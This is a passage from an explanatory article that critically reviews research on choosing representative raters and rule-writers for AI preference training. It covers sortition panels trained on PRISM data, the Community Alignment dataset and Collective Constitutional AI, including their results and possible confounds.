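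To compare the models, the researchers used 75 rules for AI behaviour that Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had compiled from the proposals and votes of about 1,000 American adults. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule, which made 3,000 in total. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question, five times over, with the answers in random order. The scores below are the average number of other models ranked lower, from 0 to 4:

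| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average passes through the data | Score, 1B | Score, 3B | Score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Whole pool, weighted by selection probability | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
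| No preference training | none | none | none | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

At the largest size, the panel-trained model beat the model trained on the whole pool in 61.8 per cent of comparisons and the model trained on PRISM's American subset in 57.6 per cent. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0 per cent.

Sana and colleagues conclude that the advantage of representative data grows with model size. The panel's lead over the American subset did grow, as did the weighted model's lead over the unweighted one. But the panel's lead over the whole pool didn't grow steadily: from the smallest model to the largest, it was 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53 points. The largest model also came from a different Llama release than the other two.

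### Other explanations for the panel's lead

The experiment shows that the choice of training data affected the result, but representativeness is only one possible reason. Just 56 of the 145 panel members belonged to PRISM's US study group, while 27 were from the UK group and the rest from elsewhere. Yet the panel did better than 230 Americans matched on age, ethnicity and gender, which one might not expect if resembling American adults raised the score. The additional quotas might have compensated for the panel's nationalities, but the experiment can't show that they did.

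The weighted model provides a stronger test of the effect of demographic balance. It has the same expected objective as a model trained on a random panel, so better balance should help both. Yet weighting raised the largest model's score by only 0.08 points, about a seventh of the 0.53-point gap between the panel and the unweighted pool. Demographics usually explain little of people's judgments, so balance more plausibly accounts for the small gain from weighting than for the panel's large gain.

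Weighting may have had less effect in practice than in the formula. For each update, Sana and colleagues divided by the total weight of the comparisons in the batch, so the weight of a comparison in a batch by itself would cancel out. Each update used about 33 comparisons, so most of the effect should have remained, unless the software applied the division to smaller batches.

Luck in the draw could also explain the panel's win rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 60.2 to 63.4 per cent, reflects variation between questions. It does not measure how much the win rate would vary between panels drawn by the same lottery. Random groups of 100 PRISM participants disagree about which models are best, so two panels of 145 could well produce noticeably different models.

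Training also went through the panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full pool's twice. The four trained models ranked in order of repetition, with the panel model first, the American-subset model second and the two full-pool models last. Because they all started from a model that had not been trained to hold a conversation, stronger training on any sensible answers might have improved their scores.

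Sana and colleagues also tested whether the result came from how much each model's parameters had changed. Training on the smaller datasets had changed them more, by 0.275 per cent for the panel and 0.291 per cent for the American subset, compared with about 0.24 per cent for the other two. The researchers retrained the panel and American models with 2,200 and 2,100 updates, so that all four models had changed by about the same amount. The order stayed the same, and the panel's lead over the unweighted pool shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50 points, so the size of the change probably doesn't explain the result. Repetition still could, since the model was still trained on each of the panel's comparisons about 12 times.

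The unweighted baseline also differed in apparently giving more influence to raters with more comparisons. In their list of training runs, Sana and colleagues mention giving each rater equal influence for the panel and the weighted model, but not for the full-pool model, whose data they label as unweighted. The effect may be small, because PRISM asked everyone for the same number of conversations, but comparing the panel with the pool does not separate it from the effect of the quotas.

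Finally, the answers were judged by GPT-5.2 rather than by people. Its rankings usually matched its own earlier ones, which shows that it was consistent but not that Americans would agree with it. It also slightly favoured longer answers, which won 53.7 per cent of the time. This preference is too weak to explain the panel's lead, but it is larger than the weighted model's advantage of 52.0 to 48.0.

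A clearer experiment would train models on several panels from the lottery and on several random groups of 145 people chosen without quotas, using the same number of comparisons and updates for each. If the random groups did equally well, the quotas would not be the cause. The later abstract of *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* reports tests with other panel sizes and a second dataset, and calls the correction useful but "dataset-dependent". The panel gave the best result on PRISM, but weighting was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much of the higher-quality data.

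*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used PRISM to simulate juries that vote on a model's answers. In its preliminary analysis, both the jury's composition and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially, particularly when jurors' preferences varied widely. Better selection can change little when jurors have similar preferences.

### When the candidate answers are too alike

Raters can also look more similar than they are because the answers they rate are nearly the same. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the ratings can't reveal this difference, however carefully the developer chose the raters.

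To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer. Preferences varied widely in every country.

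The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and away from tradition and economic or physical security. By the researchers' measure, the models' range of values matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model answered a request four times independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets of four answers included a traditional one.

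Raters can choose only from the answers they are shown, which limits how much the choice of raters can affect the data. Suppose 15 per cent of cases include a traditional answer, traditional raters always choose it, other raters never do, and all raters otherwise choose alike. If traditional raters make up 40 per cent of one panel and 10 per cent of another, the panels' choices differ in 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent, of cases. A developer might conclude that the composition of the panel hardly matters, when the difference is small because so few cases include a traditional answer.

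Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write, together, four answers that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. In the example, the two panels would then differ in 18 per cent of cases.

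The researchers also tested whether models can learn from such data. They took the opening messages from PRISM and had GPT-4o act as a rater who always preferred the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, none of the four training methods reliably moved a model towards the chosen value, and fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions about as often as chance would predict. When the answers were deliberately varied and all written by one model, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the test measures what a model can learn from the candidate answers rather than what people want. The result is directly relevant to Sana and colleagues' experiment, which used PRISM's original answers.

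The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the five countries. For each opening message, three answers came from negatively correlated sampling and one was an ordinary Llama answer. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so a developer can compare different people's preferences on the same question. PRISM participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so differences in their ratings may partly reflect differences in what they asked.

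Zhang and colleagues also built subsets for all five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total. They avoid calling these subsets representative because the subsets, unlike their survey, don't match the population on education or region. A developer who uses only the balanced subsets loses the judgments of the other 1,388 annotators, or 39 per cent of the total. Sana and colleagues' panel left out far more, 90 per cent of the raters. The training experiments varied the answers, not the annotators, so they don't show whether balancing the annotators would change a model.

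### Asking the public for rules

People who write rules for a model don't depend on a list of candidate answers. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults for Collective Constitutional AI through the survey company PureSpectrum. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but it had no quota for race because the company's tools didn't track it.

The researchers also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, after a pilot without this filter had problems with data quality. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But the other 42 per cent had not, and people unfamiliar with AI may want different rules for it.

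Participants voted on one another's statements on a version of Polis, a more limited exchange than the deliberation in a citizens' assembly. The researchers provided the first 21 statements, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing rules. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought training couldn't achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, leaving 275 statements.

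They then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes, one with about 65 per cent of people and the other with 35 per cent. Each statement's score was

share of the first group that agrees × share of the second group that agrees.

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to become a rule. If everyone in the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller group agreed with a statement, 86 per cent of participants would support it, but it would score only 0.60 and fail. The smaller group could therefore block a rule, even though nobody had listed it as a group in advance. The researchers set the threshold to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's rules, and merged similar statements.

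This method favours rules that nearly everyone accepts, so the result is a poor measure of the effect of demographic balance. If both opinion groups support a rule, a skewed panel will probably support it too. The score tends to remove the rules on which a panel's composition would matter most.

Huang and colleagues used constitutional AI to train two models, one with the public's rules and one with Anthropic's. The model with the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The two models performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the model with the public's rules tended to reframe the matter positively, while the other might refuse to answer.

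The experiment shows that replacing the developer's rules with the public's can change a model without making it less capable. It doesn't show how much the representative sample contributed, because the researchers didn't train a third model on rules from an unrepresentative group of the same size. They also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules. The lower bias scores are therefore evidence of a useful change, but they don't show that the model behaves as the American public would want.
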